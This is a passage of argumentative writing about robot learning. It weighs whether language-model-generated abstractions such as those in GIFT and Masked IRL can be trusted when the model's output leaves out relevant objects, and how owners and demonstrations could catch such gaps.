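A readable list helps people correct wrong entries more than it helps them notice missing ones. The participants who corrected GPT-4's lists could see every possible shape and colour. A robot's owner can't see all the possibilities, so she has to think of missing entries herself or wait until the robot asks about them.

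Another reply is that demonstrations can correct the language model's mistakes. Masked IRL supports this, since its soft penalty let the robot recover from wrong marks that ruined the stricter method. But demonstrations provide no evidence about an object that first appears after training, and GIFT relies on the language model most in that case.

The strongest defence of building abstractions with language models is that handwritten features also depend on somebody's unexamined common sense, and a design team is familiar with far fewer objects and accidents than a language model's training data covers. This is a good reason to use a language model to generate concerns, but a much weaker reason to treat an object as harmless because the model's output omits it. A cautious robot could accept new concerns from the model freely but check with its owner before ignoring an unfamiliar object, though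 this would lead to more questions and some needless detours.
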